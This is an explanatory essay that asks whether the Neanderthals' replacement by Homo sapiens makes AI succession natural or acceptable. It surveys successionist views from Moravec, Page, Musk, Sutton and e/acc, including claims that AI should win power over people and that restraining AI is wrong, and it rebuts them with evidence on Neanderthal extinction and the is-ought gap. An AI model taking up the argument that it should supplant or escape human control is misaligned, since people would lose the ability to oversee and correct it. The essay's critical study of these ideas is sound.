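# Does Homo sapiens replacing the Neanderthals make AI succession natural or acceptable?

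## What is the evolutionary argument for AI replacing humans, and who makes it?

AI succession means AI systems taking over from humans as the dominant intelligence, whether or not humans survive the change. Most people who discuss it treat it as a danger. A smaller group, the successionists, think it would be acceptable or even good. Some of them appeal to evolution, arguing that species have always replaced other species, so machines replacing humans would continue an old pattern. The Neanderthals, the example closest to us, were a human population that lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. They disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after our own species, *Homo sapiens*, had spread into their territory.

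Laid out in steps, the evolutionary argument runs like this:

1. *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals.
2. That displacement was a natural event, and few people regret it.
3. AI displacing humans would be the same kind of event.
4. So AI displacing humans would be natural, and humans should accept it.

People who argue this way often add that nobody could stop the process. They are then making a forecast that succession will happen, a claim that it is a natural process, and a value judgement that it is good. Each needs separate support, and a person can hold any one without the others. Someone may expect AI to take over and dread it. Someone who thinks smallpox was natural may still be glad that vaccination wiped it out. Someone may also think AI succession would be wonderful but fear that governments will prevent it.

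The argument relies on two biological ideas, natural selection and descent. Natural selection happens when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Traits that help reproduction then become more common over the generations. The process doesn't aim at intelligence or anything else. In biology, a descendant is an organism or population linked to an ancestor by an unbroken chain of reproduction. AI systems inherit no genes, so successionists who call AI humanity's offspring are using the word loosely, to mean that humans built it and that it carries human culture forward.

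### Replacing humans or transforming them

Transhumanists also talk about a posthuman future, but they want humans to use technology to transform themselves, by living much longer, becoming more intelligent or perhaps copying their minds into computers. Successionists are content for machines that were never human to replace humanity.

The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label "successionism" hides how much the two camps share. Torres argues that in both visions, posthumans run the world and biological humans become obsolete. The camps disagree about whether the posthumans should be transformed versions of us or autonomous machines that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres calls both camps pro-extinctionist and worries that readers who hear only about successionists will think the rest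 of Silicon Valley wants the human species to survive.

Some transhumanists say that ordinary humans could live on alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because beings who no longer needed humans would have little reason to leave them any resources. That prediction about posthumans may be right, but it can't show what transhumanists want. Torres grants that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and one of Torres's examples, would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out. The objection is a good reason not to treat successionists as the only people who foresee an end to biological humanity, but transhumanists who want to become posthuman still differ from successionists who want something else to replace humans.

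### From *Mind Children* to the "biological bootloader"

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an early and unusually frank version of the argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He began from the fact that humans pass on culture as well as genes. Culture changes much faster, and a growing share of it is stored outside human bodies, in libraries and computers, though it still needs people to keep it going. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he argued, culture can evolve without human biology. Moravec called this a genetic takeover, in which human DNA has lost "the evolutionary race to a new kind of competition".

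Ten years later, in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot* (1998), Moravec wrote that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence". He was less alarmed by this than many others were, because he thought of the machines as humanity's children, "ourselves in more potent form". He advised humans to give them every advantage and to bow out "when we can no longer ...".

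*Robot* also contains a precedent from natural history. South America was once an island continent full of marsupials, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined it to North America, northern placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems eliminated almost all of the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He argued that superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) brought this argument to a wide audience in *Why the future doesn't need us*, where he presented it as a reason for alarm.

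The marsupial example is the closest Moravec comes to the Neanderthal comparison. He uses it to forecast what happens to the weaker competitor when nothing intervenes, and relies on the idea that the robots are our children to persuade readers that the outcome is fine. He also thought that people could intervene, at least for a time. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) imagined voters taxing fully automated industries to pay everyone a pension, which would amount to a "long, comfortable retirement" for the whole human race. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth. The line between successionist and transhumanist was already blurry in 1993, since on his account humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view".

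Two other computer scientists continued the theme into the 2000s. In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis divided humanity into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines called artilects ("artificial intellects"), and Terrans, who would fight to stop them. He predicted that the dispute would end in a war that killed billions, and his own sympathies lay with the Cosmists, despite misgivings. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose work on neural networks in the 1990s shaped modern AI, has given a calmer account in many talks and interviews. He sees AI as another step in the universe's movement towards greater complexity, and expects self-improving machines to spread into space, where most of the matter and energy is, and leave humans behind without much interest in them. De Garis's forecast is hard to reconcile with any claim that succession simply unfolds, because people who fight a war over whether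 to build the machines are making a choice.

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has had far more influence over what gets built. The public knows his views second-hand, mainly through the physicist Max Tegmark. David A. Price cites Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) in a Wall Street Journal essay of October 2025, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reprints long extracts from the essay. According to Frank Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Page argued at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015 that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, that restraining digital minds would be wrong, and that people should let the best minds win. The phrase "natural and desirable" combines the second claim and the third without an argument for getting from one to the other.

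According to both Tegmark and Musk, Page called Musk a "speciesist" for disagreeing with him, meaning someone who gives a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. This charge is a moral argument, and a more serious one than the appeal to evolution, because it would still have to be answered if AI had nothing to do with evolution.

Musk has since sounded closer to Page. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and then has nothing left to do. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collected reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*.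 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to mean that humanity is building a successor species. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) noted that he was still warning about AI risk. We can't tell from one sentence what Musk thinks should happen to humans afterwards, but he now uses the bootloader image to describe a possible success rather than a fear.

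### Richard Sutton's case

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is the scientist who most prominently defends succession today. He helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a January 2024 cover story, traces Sutton's position to a 2015 talk. He asked the audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone, then asked whether it is "so bad" that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. The wording makes the question too easy because it shifts from everyone being killed to humans not being the final form of intelligence. Many people could accept the latter, much as parents accept that they are not the last generation. When the magazine asked him about it, Sutton replied that biological extinction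 was not the point, since human understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans".

By 2023 Sutton was arguing that humans owe powerful AI some freedom. Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a session at a University of Toronto conference that June, where Sutton said that treating such systems as slaves would be unethical, that some might be more like citizens than tools, and that they might eventually become our "successors". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, agreed with much of this but questioned the assumption of conquest behind many discussions of AI risk. He said the historical record contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton answered that he too wanted to get away from dominance. If Agüera y Arcas is right about the record, there is one less reason to fear AI,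 but the evolutionary argument also lacks the precedent it needs.

A couple of weeks later, Sutton gave a keynote in Shanghai titled "AI Succession". Jacobin reported him saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first phrase is identical to Moravec's from 1998, so Sutton may well have been quoting him.

Sutton gave his fullest explanation in September 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about succession in the interview *Richard Sutton*. He began with a forecast based on four premises: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented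 humans is inevitable".

The first premise matters because a united humanity could in principle decide not to build a successor. The conclusion is broad enough that augmented humans would satisfy it, so a transhumanist could accept it without accepting that machines should replace anybody. Patel agreed with all four premises. Sutton said that succession could go well or badly, and did not claim that the premises made the outcome good. He then turned to how people should feel about it.

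Here he gave two reasons for thinking positively. The first is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. The second takes what he called the point of view of the universe, in which dust gave rise to stars, stars to planets, planets to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child, though nobody can yet explain the child's intelligence. He said that the makers of AI systems will understand them and can therefore redesign them, and that in time AI systems will design one another. In his view, humans should be proud to bring this transition about.

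Sutton's account differs from Darwinian evolution because natural selection works on replicators, and his last stage begins where replication stops mattering. Biological evolution therefore can't support his argument. It depends on the claim that the later stages are better than the earlier ones, or at least worth celebrating, and the sequence alone doesn't establish that. Landymore found a related problem in the wider outlook, whose supporters call humanity an expendable stepping stone yet assume that producing intelligence matters greatly to the cosmos. Sutton himself said that it "feels to me like a choice" whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or to be horrified by them, and if it is one, the history of the universe doesn't settle it.

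The Neanderthals came up just after this, when Sutton was checking that he had understood a question from Patel. Patel had asked how we should feel about future generations of humans who are more capable than we are, and had said that some possible future humans would worry him. Sutton suggested that "maybe we are like the Neanderthals that give rise to Homo sapiens", and that perhaps *Homo sapiens* will give rise to a new group of people. Patel replied, "Something like that." Sutton did not present the Neanderthals as proof that succession is acceptable. He also described them as the ancestors of *Homo sapiens*, whereas the numbered argument depends on their having lost an encounter.

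Patel replied that kinship alone is little reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human too, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to give them power. Sutton answered that most people have little say over the world as it is, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind of change to expect.

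Sutton then warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have things their way because they were here first. Patel suggested raising children as a model. Good parents don't plan a child's career, but they do try to pass on honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are universal values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said this stops nobody from giving their children a good education. Patel has the better argument. He had already conceded that succession is coming, but the more certain it is that successors will hold power, the more their values matter. Sutton accepted part of this and added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". Succession that most of humanity did not want would fail that condition, even if it were inevitable.

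In his public lectures, Sutton has tended to combine predicting the rise of AI with welcoming it. In June 2025 he told an audience in Singapore that AI is "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe" and that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). Three months later, in a speech reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he called fear of AI "exaggerated" and blamed organisations and people who benefit from stoking it. In the abstract for *The future of AI*, a February talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) wrote that AI can be seen as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development, "in which case" people should welcome it bravely, proudly and as an adventure. With "in which case", he infers that people should welcome AI from its inevitability alone.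 But people don't take the inevitability of ageing as a reason to be proud of it, so inevitability is not enough to justify welcoming AI.

### Who uses the Neanderthals, and how many people agree

None of these people rests the case on the Neanderthals. Moravec appealed to marsupials and children, Page to cosmic evolution, Schmidhuber to complexity, and Sutton to the stages of the universe. The four-step argument is therefore largely a reconstruction. It combines a comparison that comes up easily in conversation with a conclusion that prominent successionists usually reach through other arguments. Somebody may well defend it in exactly that form, but it would be unfair to attribute it to Sutton because of one remark in an interview.

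The closest Sutton has come to the underlying thought is in his comments to Price for the Wall Street Journal. He said that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species eventually go extinct. But he set a condition: human extinction would be OK, he thought, if humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be. The frequency of extinction makes the idea sound less shocking, but the justification would have to come from this condition, which concerns value.

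Price calls people who hold such views the "cheerful apocalyptics" and says their position is niche but has influential believers. One of them is Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur who wants humans to build a "worthy successor". Price heard two value judgements in how they talk. One is a distaste for the human body as slow and fragile, and the other is a version of "might makes right". The second fits Page, who advised letting the best minds win, better than it fits Sutton, who talks constantly about cooperation.

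Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that talk like this is common wherever AI researchers meet, and that some of them regard favouring people over AI as a sort of mind virus. He said there were few actual believers, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". This is his impression, and no survey supports it. The number of believers would be a poor measure of how much the belief matters, because a single founder or chief scientist can shape what a large laboratory builds.

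## How did the Neanderthals disappear, and does the comparison with AI hold?

The evolutionary argument starts from the claim that *Homo sapiens* displaced the Neanderthals. Archaeologists and geneticists broadly agree on when the Neanderthals disappeared, but they still disagree about why.

Neanderthals and modern humans descended from a common ancestor, and neither lineage gave rise to the other. They split about 520,000 to 630,000 years ago, according to *Tracing Neanderthal ancestry patterns through successive population expansions in Europe* (Tsoupas, Quilodrán and colleagues, 2026). Neanderthals evolved in Eurasia and our own species in Africa. Modern humans spread into Eurasia between about 60,000 and 40,000 years ago, met Neanderthals there and had children with them. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites two genetic estimates that place most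 of this interbreeding in a single period, either 50,500 to 43,500 or 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Populations outside sub-Saharan Africa still carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA on average, with individuals ranging from 1% to 4%.

The Neanderthals added a little ancestry to *Homo sapiens*, a species that already existed. They did not "give rise to" it, contrary to Sutton's passing remark. The relationship may be more complicated than the word "sister" implies. Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, argues that Neanderthals formed when an early modern human population expanded into Europe between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago and mixed with the people already there, who contributed around 95% of the resulting ancestry. If Reich is right, some Neanderthal ancestry came from early modern humans, the reverse of what Sutton suggested.

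### Four kinds of explanation

*A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) sorts the proposed causes into four groups. In demographic explanations, the Neanderthals were too few and lived too far apart to last. In environmental explanations, they disappeared because of climate, volcanic eruptions or diseases that modern humans brought. In competition explanations, modern humans took the food and territory that Neanderthals needed. The fourth group is based on admixture, which is interbreeding that leaves genes of one population in the other. In these explanations, modern humans absorbed the Neanderthals into their own much larger population. All four kinds of explanation can be partly true at once.

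*An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology* (Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt, 2021) reports a 2020 survey in which 216 respondents, most of them academic specialists, rated how strongly various factors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, on a scale from 0 to 6. Demographic factors averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competition 2.40. Small population size scored highest by a wide margin, at 4.44. A social advantage for modern humans scored 3.19 and a cognitive advantage only 2.19, though respondents disagreed widely about the latter. The questionnaire did not offer admixture as an option, and only two people wrote it in.

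A survey of experts is weak evidence about events 40,000 years ago, and fewer than a third of the researchers the team emailed replied. But the survey does show that experts still dispute whether modern humans won because they were cleverer. The team also tested whether respondents' politics or speciesism predicted their answers, and found no reliable link.

### Small numbers and bad luck

Some of the support for a demographic explanation comes from computer models. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) used software designed for endangered animals, with birth and death rates based on modern hunter-gatherers. They deliberately gave individual Neanderthals no disadvantage and left out competition. Then they added inbreeding, chance variation in births, deaths and sex ratio, and Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when there are too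 few others around. For example, people in a sparse population struggle to find a partner, and a band may have too few adults to hunt together or help with children.

Inbreeding alone threatened only populations of about 50. Allee effects were much more dangerous. The team modelled them by setting the share of women who give birth in a given year at 0.33 × N/(N + A), where N is population size and A is the strength of the effect. Without an Allee effect, a woman has a child every three years. In a population of 1,000, all ten simulations ended in extinction within 10,000 years once A reached 301. The share of women giving birth is then 0.33 × 1,000/1,301, or about 0.25, which means a child every four years. That is within the range of average gaps among living hunter-gatherers, which run from 2.3 to 5.4 years.

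Nobody knows the value of A for Neanderthals, so the model shows that a modest Allee effect would have been enough to wipe them out, but not that they suffered one. The timing is a harder problem, because Neanderthals had lived in small numbers for hundreds of thousands of years and died out only when modern humans arrived. Vaesen and colleagues reply that small populations eventually die out by chance, and that modern humans may have hastened this by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. In that scenario, modern humans helped cause the extinction without being superior to the Neanderthals or competing with them for food.

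In another model, a very small drop in fertility can be enough for extinction. *Living on the edge* (Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2019) started with a roughly stable population. Lowering the fertility of the youngest mothers by 2.7% raised the chance of extinction, defined as falling below 5,000 people, from 26% to 53%. An 8% cut raised it to 93%. This makes the disappearance easy to explain, perhaps too easy, because almost any lasting setback would have caused it and we can't tell from the model which one did.

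Ancient DNA gives a more direct test of one demographic explanation, slow genetic decay. Natural selection removes harmful mutations less effectively in small populations, so the mutations can build up until the population dies out. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, recovered DNA from 27 Neanderthals at ten sites in Belgium and France, all from roughly the last 12,000 years before the species vanished. They compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutation and found no significant rise on any. Genetic diversity did not fall either, and a well-preserved genome from Goyet in Belgium had none of the signs of mating between close relatives that geneticists had found in Siberian Neanderthals.

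This result is compatible with low genetic diversity, as long as diversity was not falling. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, a study of DNA inherited through the mother, traces most late European Neanderthals to one expansion from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago and finds them genetically very similar. But the Belgian and French genomes are evidence against progressive genetic deterioration as the main cause, at least in that region. They don't rule out Allee effects or bad luck, although groups this well connected would have had less trouble finding partners.

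### Replacement without superiority

Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, examined whether one population could replace another if the two were equally able. They simulated Europe as a fixed number of territories, each with one band, and gave no band an advantage over another. At every step, a random band dies out and a copy of another random band takes its place. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrives from Africa and may take the empty territory instead.

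In Kolodny and Feldman's model, the Neanderthals always disappear if only modern humans migrate into Europe. Modern humans can die out there and return with later migrants, but once the last Neanderthal band dies, no others can replace it. When they allowed migration in both directions, the population with the larger homeland still usually replaced the other, with odds close to the square of the size ratio. A population three times as large would be roughly nine times as likely to replace the other as to be replaced. Even a slight advantage for the Neanderthals would probably not have saved them.

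The certainty comes from assuming one-way migration, which is reasonable because archaeologists have found no sign of Neanderthals in Africa. The model also assumes that both populations wanted the same territories. Kolodny and Feldman offer the model as a null hypothesis, to be ruled out before anyone concludes that modern humans must have been better at something. They think the two populations probably differed in ways that affected survival, but doubt that anyone can say which had the advantage overall.

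Interbreeding could produce a similar result without any band dying out. Suppose newcomers replace 1% of a population's ancestry in each generation. After 300 generations, or 7,500 years at 25 years per generation, about 5% of the original ancestry is left (0.99^300). Neither group in this example is superior, and nobody living through it would notice much change.

Amadei and colleagues used the same arithmetic in their model. If new arrivals make up a fraction χ of the population in each round of immigration, a fraction (1 − χ)^j of the original gene pool remains after j rounds. They found that with rounds 50 to 150 years apart, and new arrivals making up 0.8% to 8% of the population each time, immigration would replace nearly all Neanderthal genes within 10,000 to 30,000 years. They assume an effectively endless supply of modern humans.

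DNA from late Neanderthals fits this theory poorly. Geneticists have DNA from the cell nuclei of 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report that none shows recent modern human ancestry. A population partway through dilution should include many people of mixed ancestry. Amadei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that the people we can still recognise as Neanderthals at that date came from the few isolated groups that dilution had missed. That is possible, but it means that unmixed late Neanderthals can no longer count as evidence against the model.

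Mixed individuals do turn up among modern humans. All 13 modern humans from Eurasia older than 40,000 years whose genomes have been sequenced had Neanderthal ancestry, and four of them had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Perhaps the children of mixed couples mostly grew up in modern human groups, one of the explanations Bossoms Mesa and colleagues consider. Even so, mixing seems to have been rare. In simulations fitted to ancient European DNA, Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that fewer than 0.8% of contacts between the two populations led to fertile offspring. Modern humans did absorb some Neanderthals, but this is unlikely to fully explain why the Neanderthals disappeared.

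### The case for competition

Climate alone seems insufficient to explain the Neanderthals' disappearance. Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, mapped where Neanderthals could have lived and found that large, highly suitable areas persisted throughout the period. But their maps stop before the final collapse, and conditions differed from place to place. In a simulation of Iberia by Shao and colleagues, Neanderthals were already declining and mostly confined to coastal refuges when modern humans arrived, and a severe cold spell had probably sped up the decline.

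The best argument that competition drove the Neanderthals extinct is the timing. They survived ice ages and warm periods for some 200,000 years, then vanished within a few thousand years of sharing Europe with Homo sapiens. Ecologists would expect this from the competitive exclusion principle, under which two species that depend on exactly the same resources can't live side by side indefinitely. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* applies the principle to this case. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, combined archaeological sites with climate simulations and concluded that the two populations exploited similar niches.

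Supporters of the competition explanation can also point out that around the time of the replacement and in the 10,000 years after it, population densities in many parts of Europe rose between twofold and tenfold, art became much more common, and tools became more complex. Kolodny and Feldman answer that the meeting of the two populations may have caused this burst of culture, so it can't be assumed to have caused the replacement. They add that the two groups' tools in the Levant from just before the replacement are indistinguishable.

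Some kind of competition probably mattered, because the timing of the Neanderthals' disappearance is hard to explain if modern humans had nothing to do with it. But nobody has shown that greater intelligence decided the outcome. Modern humans could have prevailed through greater numbers, wider social networks or a steady supply of migrants, and competition would have been far more dangerous to a Neanderthal population that was already small.

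### Testing the comparison with AI

In the comparison, AI corresponds to *Homo sapiens* and humanity to the Neanderthals. The first problem is ancestry. Neanderthals and modern humans shared ancestors and had separate histories for half a million years, whereas people built AI. The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs would be humanity's descendants, not its rivals. If he is right, the Neanderthals are the wrong precedent, because they lost their territory to a sister lineage they had not produced.

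Interbreeding makes the Neanderthals' disappearance even less like AI succession. Some Neanderthals have billions of living descendants, and a Neanderthal whose child joined a modern human band could have grandchildren there. Humans and machines can't have children together. The nearest equivalent is cultural, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A successionist might say that this preserves more of humanity than scattered DNA preserves of the Neanderthals. That may be true, but preserving people's writing does nothing for their families.

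The two events could also differ greatly in speed. Amadei and colleagues cite estimates that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens coexisted in Europe for at least 5,000 to 6,000 years, which is at least 200 generations, and often for 10,000 years or more. AI as a field of research is about 70 years old, or fewer than three generations. Nobody knows how long AI succession would take, but if it came within a lifetime or two, it would happen to people who remembered the world before it, whereas no one in the dilution example above would.

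Another difference is that people design AI. Its developers choose what to build, what to train it on and whether to release it, although their control over the result is imperfect. Neanderthals played no part in making modern humans and had no influence over what modern humans wanted.

Neanderthals could hardly have seen their extinction coming, either. In the 18th century, European scholars were still debating whether species could go extinct, until Georges Cuvier's work on mammoth fossils settled the question. A Neanderthal band might have noticed strangers in the next valley, but it had no way to know that Neanderthals were declining across a continent, or to agree with other bands on a response. People today can discuss AI succession in advance and pass laws about it, so they have a decision to make that the Neanderthals did not, though they may fail to agree on it, as Sutton expects.

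The comparison is perhaps most misleading about intelligence. In the models described above, Neanderthals disappear even when they are as able as Homo sapiens, because they are few, unlucky or facing a one-way flow of newcomers. Their disappearance therefore doesn't support the successionist expectation that the most intelligent systems will end up with the resources and power. AI might turn out to be overwhelmingly more intelligent than people, and that might well decide the outcome, but the argument for this would need other evidence.

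The comparison partly holds, because a more capable competitor can displace another population without malice or even intent. It could be more capable by having more people or better connections, not only by being cleverer. Modern humans may sometimes have killed Neanderthals, but no theory of the extinction requires them to have planned it. When Degioanni and colleagues cut adult survival by 10% in their 2019 model, to represent war or an epidemic, the population collapsed extremely fast, which fits poorly with thousands of years of coexistence. Modern humans could have caused the extinction just by settling in the gaps between Neanderthal groups.

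AI systems could do something similar by taking over land, energy or jobs that people depend on, without being hostile to anyone. Another parallel comes from the neutral migration model. If organisations keep handing work to machines and rarely hand it back, machines could end up doing nearly all of it, even if they were no better than people at most of it. This is only an analogy, because employers have reasons for choosing between workers and software, while bands in the model die at random. Still, it is closer to what probably happened to the Neanderthals than the idea that the cleverer species won.

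### The same history as a warning

People who fear AI also draw on this history. In *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, kpurens argues that humans caused extinctions on every continent they settled. The extinctions came soon after people arrived and were heaviest among large mammals that competed with them directly or indirectly. Africa had far fewer extinctions, possibly because its animals had evolved alongside humans. kpurens takes some hope from that exception and from dogs, which benefited from their partnership with humans.

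Agüera y Arcas may be right that smarter beings have virtually never exterminated less smart ones, if extermination means a deliberate campaign. But some mammals died out after humans arrived without anyone planning it, and these accidental extinctions offer little reassurance if we expect AI to become smarter than we are.

A commenter on the post argues that humans outcompeted every other large-brained ape in their lineage, including the Neanderthals, and would probably go the same way "if advanced AI becomes ecologically competitive with us". This overstates the evidence. *Ardipithecus*, one of the examples, died out millions of years before *Homo sapiens* existed, and competition is only one contested explanation for the Neanderthals' disappearance. Still, it is easy for humans to feel relaxed about that disappearance because their own species replaced the Neanderthals, and the commenter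 correctly recognizes that with AI, humans would be in the Neanderthals' position.

Joy had already used Moravec's example of the marsupials as a reason for alarm in much the same way. The differences between the Neanderthals' case and AI weaken the warning as well as the reassurance, since people can foresee the danger and influence what gets built. But the precedent is bleak for the population that gets replaced. No Neanderthal population survived, and their DNA remains only in fragments in the species that replaced them. Anyone who takes comfort in their fate has to argue that we shouldn't regret it, and that is a value judgment that can't be settled with genomes or simulations.

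## Would being natural or inevitable make the replacement acceptable?

Even if AI replacing humans would be the same kind of event as the Neanderthals' disappearance, someone would still have to explain why humans should accept it. Philosophers have asked for such explanations since the 18th century, and since the late 19th century they have often done so when discussing evolution.

### From "is" to "ought"

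In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin by establishing that God exists or describing human affairs, always in terms of what is and is not. Then, without warning, every sentence has an "ought" in it. Hume thought this change mattered enormously because "ought" expresses a new relation, and he could not see how anyone could deduce it from others "entirely different from it". Philosophers now call this the is-ought gap: no statement of what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone.

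Hume argued that however closely you examine a wilful murder, you find motives, intentions and thoughts, but you don't find the vice until you notice your own disapproval. In the same way, someone could learn every fact about how AI displaced humans and still not know whether to be glad about it.

Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought it impossible to derive an "ought" from an "is" or only wanted people to explain how they did it. On either reading, the evolutionary argument is incomplete, because it moves from "natural" to "humans should accept it" without a premise connecting the two. The premise that humans should accept whatever is natural would complete the argument, but it would also commit us to accepting famine and childhood leukaemia.

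The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected the idea that being natural makes something acceptable in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He argued that evolution produced cruel impulses as well as kind ones, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". He partly blamed the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions, and Huxley wrote that if the northern hemisphere froze again, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. Few successionists would accept being replaced by lichens, so survival can't be what they admire.

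### Two naturalistic fallacies

People often call this kind of reasoning the naturalistic fallacy. In this loose sense, the fallacy is inferring that something is good because it is natural, whatever one means by "good". The philosopher G. E. Moore coined the term in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for a narrower mistake, which is defining "good" as some natural property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved. He objected that we can always ask whether a thing with that property is good. If "good" meant "more evolved", asking whether more evolved things are good would be as empty as asking whether they are more evolved.

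Moore's main example was Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who tried to connect ethics to evolution. Spencer argued that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved, then declared that it had gained "ethical sanction". Moore replied that Spencer had shown only that it was more evolved. Moore acknowledged that Spencer elsewhere held that evolved conduct is better only if life contains more pleasure than pain. But on that view, pleasure provides the justification, and evolution is at most a clue to where pleasure can be found.

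The evolutionary argument for AI succession commits the loose form of the naturalistic fallacy, because its defenders treat naturalness as a reason for acceptance but seldom claim that "good" means "natural". Someone who claimed that "ought to happen" just means "will probably happen" would commit the strict form. The difference matters because many later philosophers rejected Moore's view that goodness can't be a natural property. Agreeing with them wouldn't help a successionist. Even if goodness is happiness, for example, someone still has to show that AI succession would produce it.

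Moore also examined what "natural" could mean. In the broadest sense, it covers everything that exists in time. That includes both AI and any law that bans AI, so being natural in this sense is no reason to prefer either. In a narrower sense, it means "normal". Extinction is normal for species, but Moore pointed out that Shakespeare's excellence was abnormal and still good, so whether something is normal doesn't settle whether it is good.

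He also didn't think that progress from lower to higher forms was a law of nature. Natural selection is a law in the sense that certain conditions always bring certain results. Progress happened on Earth for a while because conditions suited it, and under other conditions the same law would lead to decline or to human extinction. So evolution may have no "next step" that AI could be.

Moore accepted that a person could believe, without committing a fallacy, that evolution has on the whole made things better. But that person has already judged the results by some standard other than evolution, and would have to judge AI by the same standard. Defenders of succession therefore need a premise about why it is good or why we are committed to accepting it, and they have offered at least three.

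### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose members want technology, and AI above all, to advance as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), two of its pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and degrades it into waste heat. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successively better ways of doing this. The movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They add that if all our ancestor species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself", human civilisation would never have emerged.

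They credit the physics to Jeremy England, who proposed dissipative adaptation. It builds on a 1999 result that compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) gives the ratio as exp(ΔQ/kT), where ΔQ is the heat released into the surroundings, T is their temperature and k is a constant. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to reverse. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with billiards. Friction turns the balls' motion into heat, and that heat will practically never send the balls back to where they started.

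England proposes that when an outside source keeps driving energy into matter, the matter should tend to settle into arrangements unusually good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the England paper that e/acc relies on, predicts this whether or not anything in the system can copy itself, so the prediction isn't specific to life, let alone intelligence.

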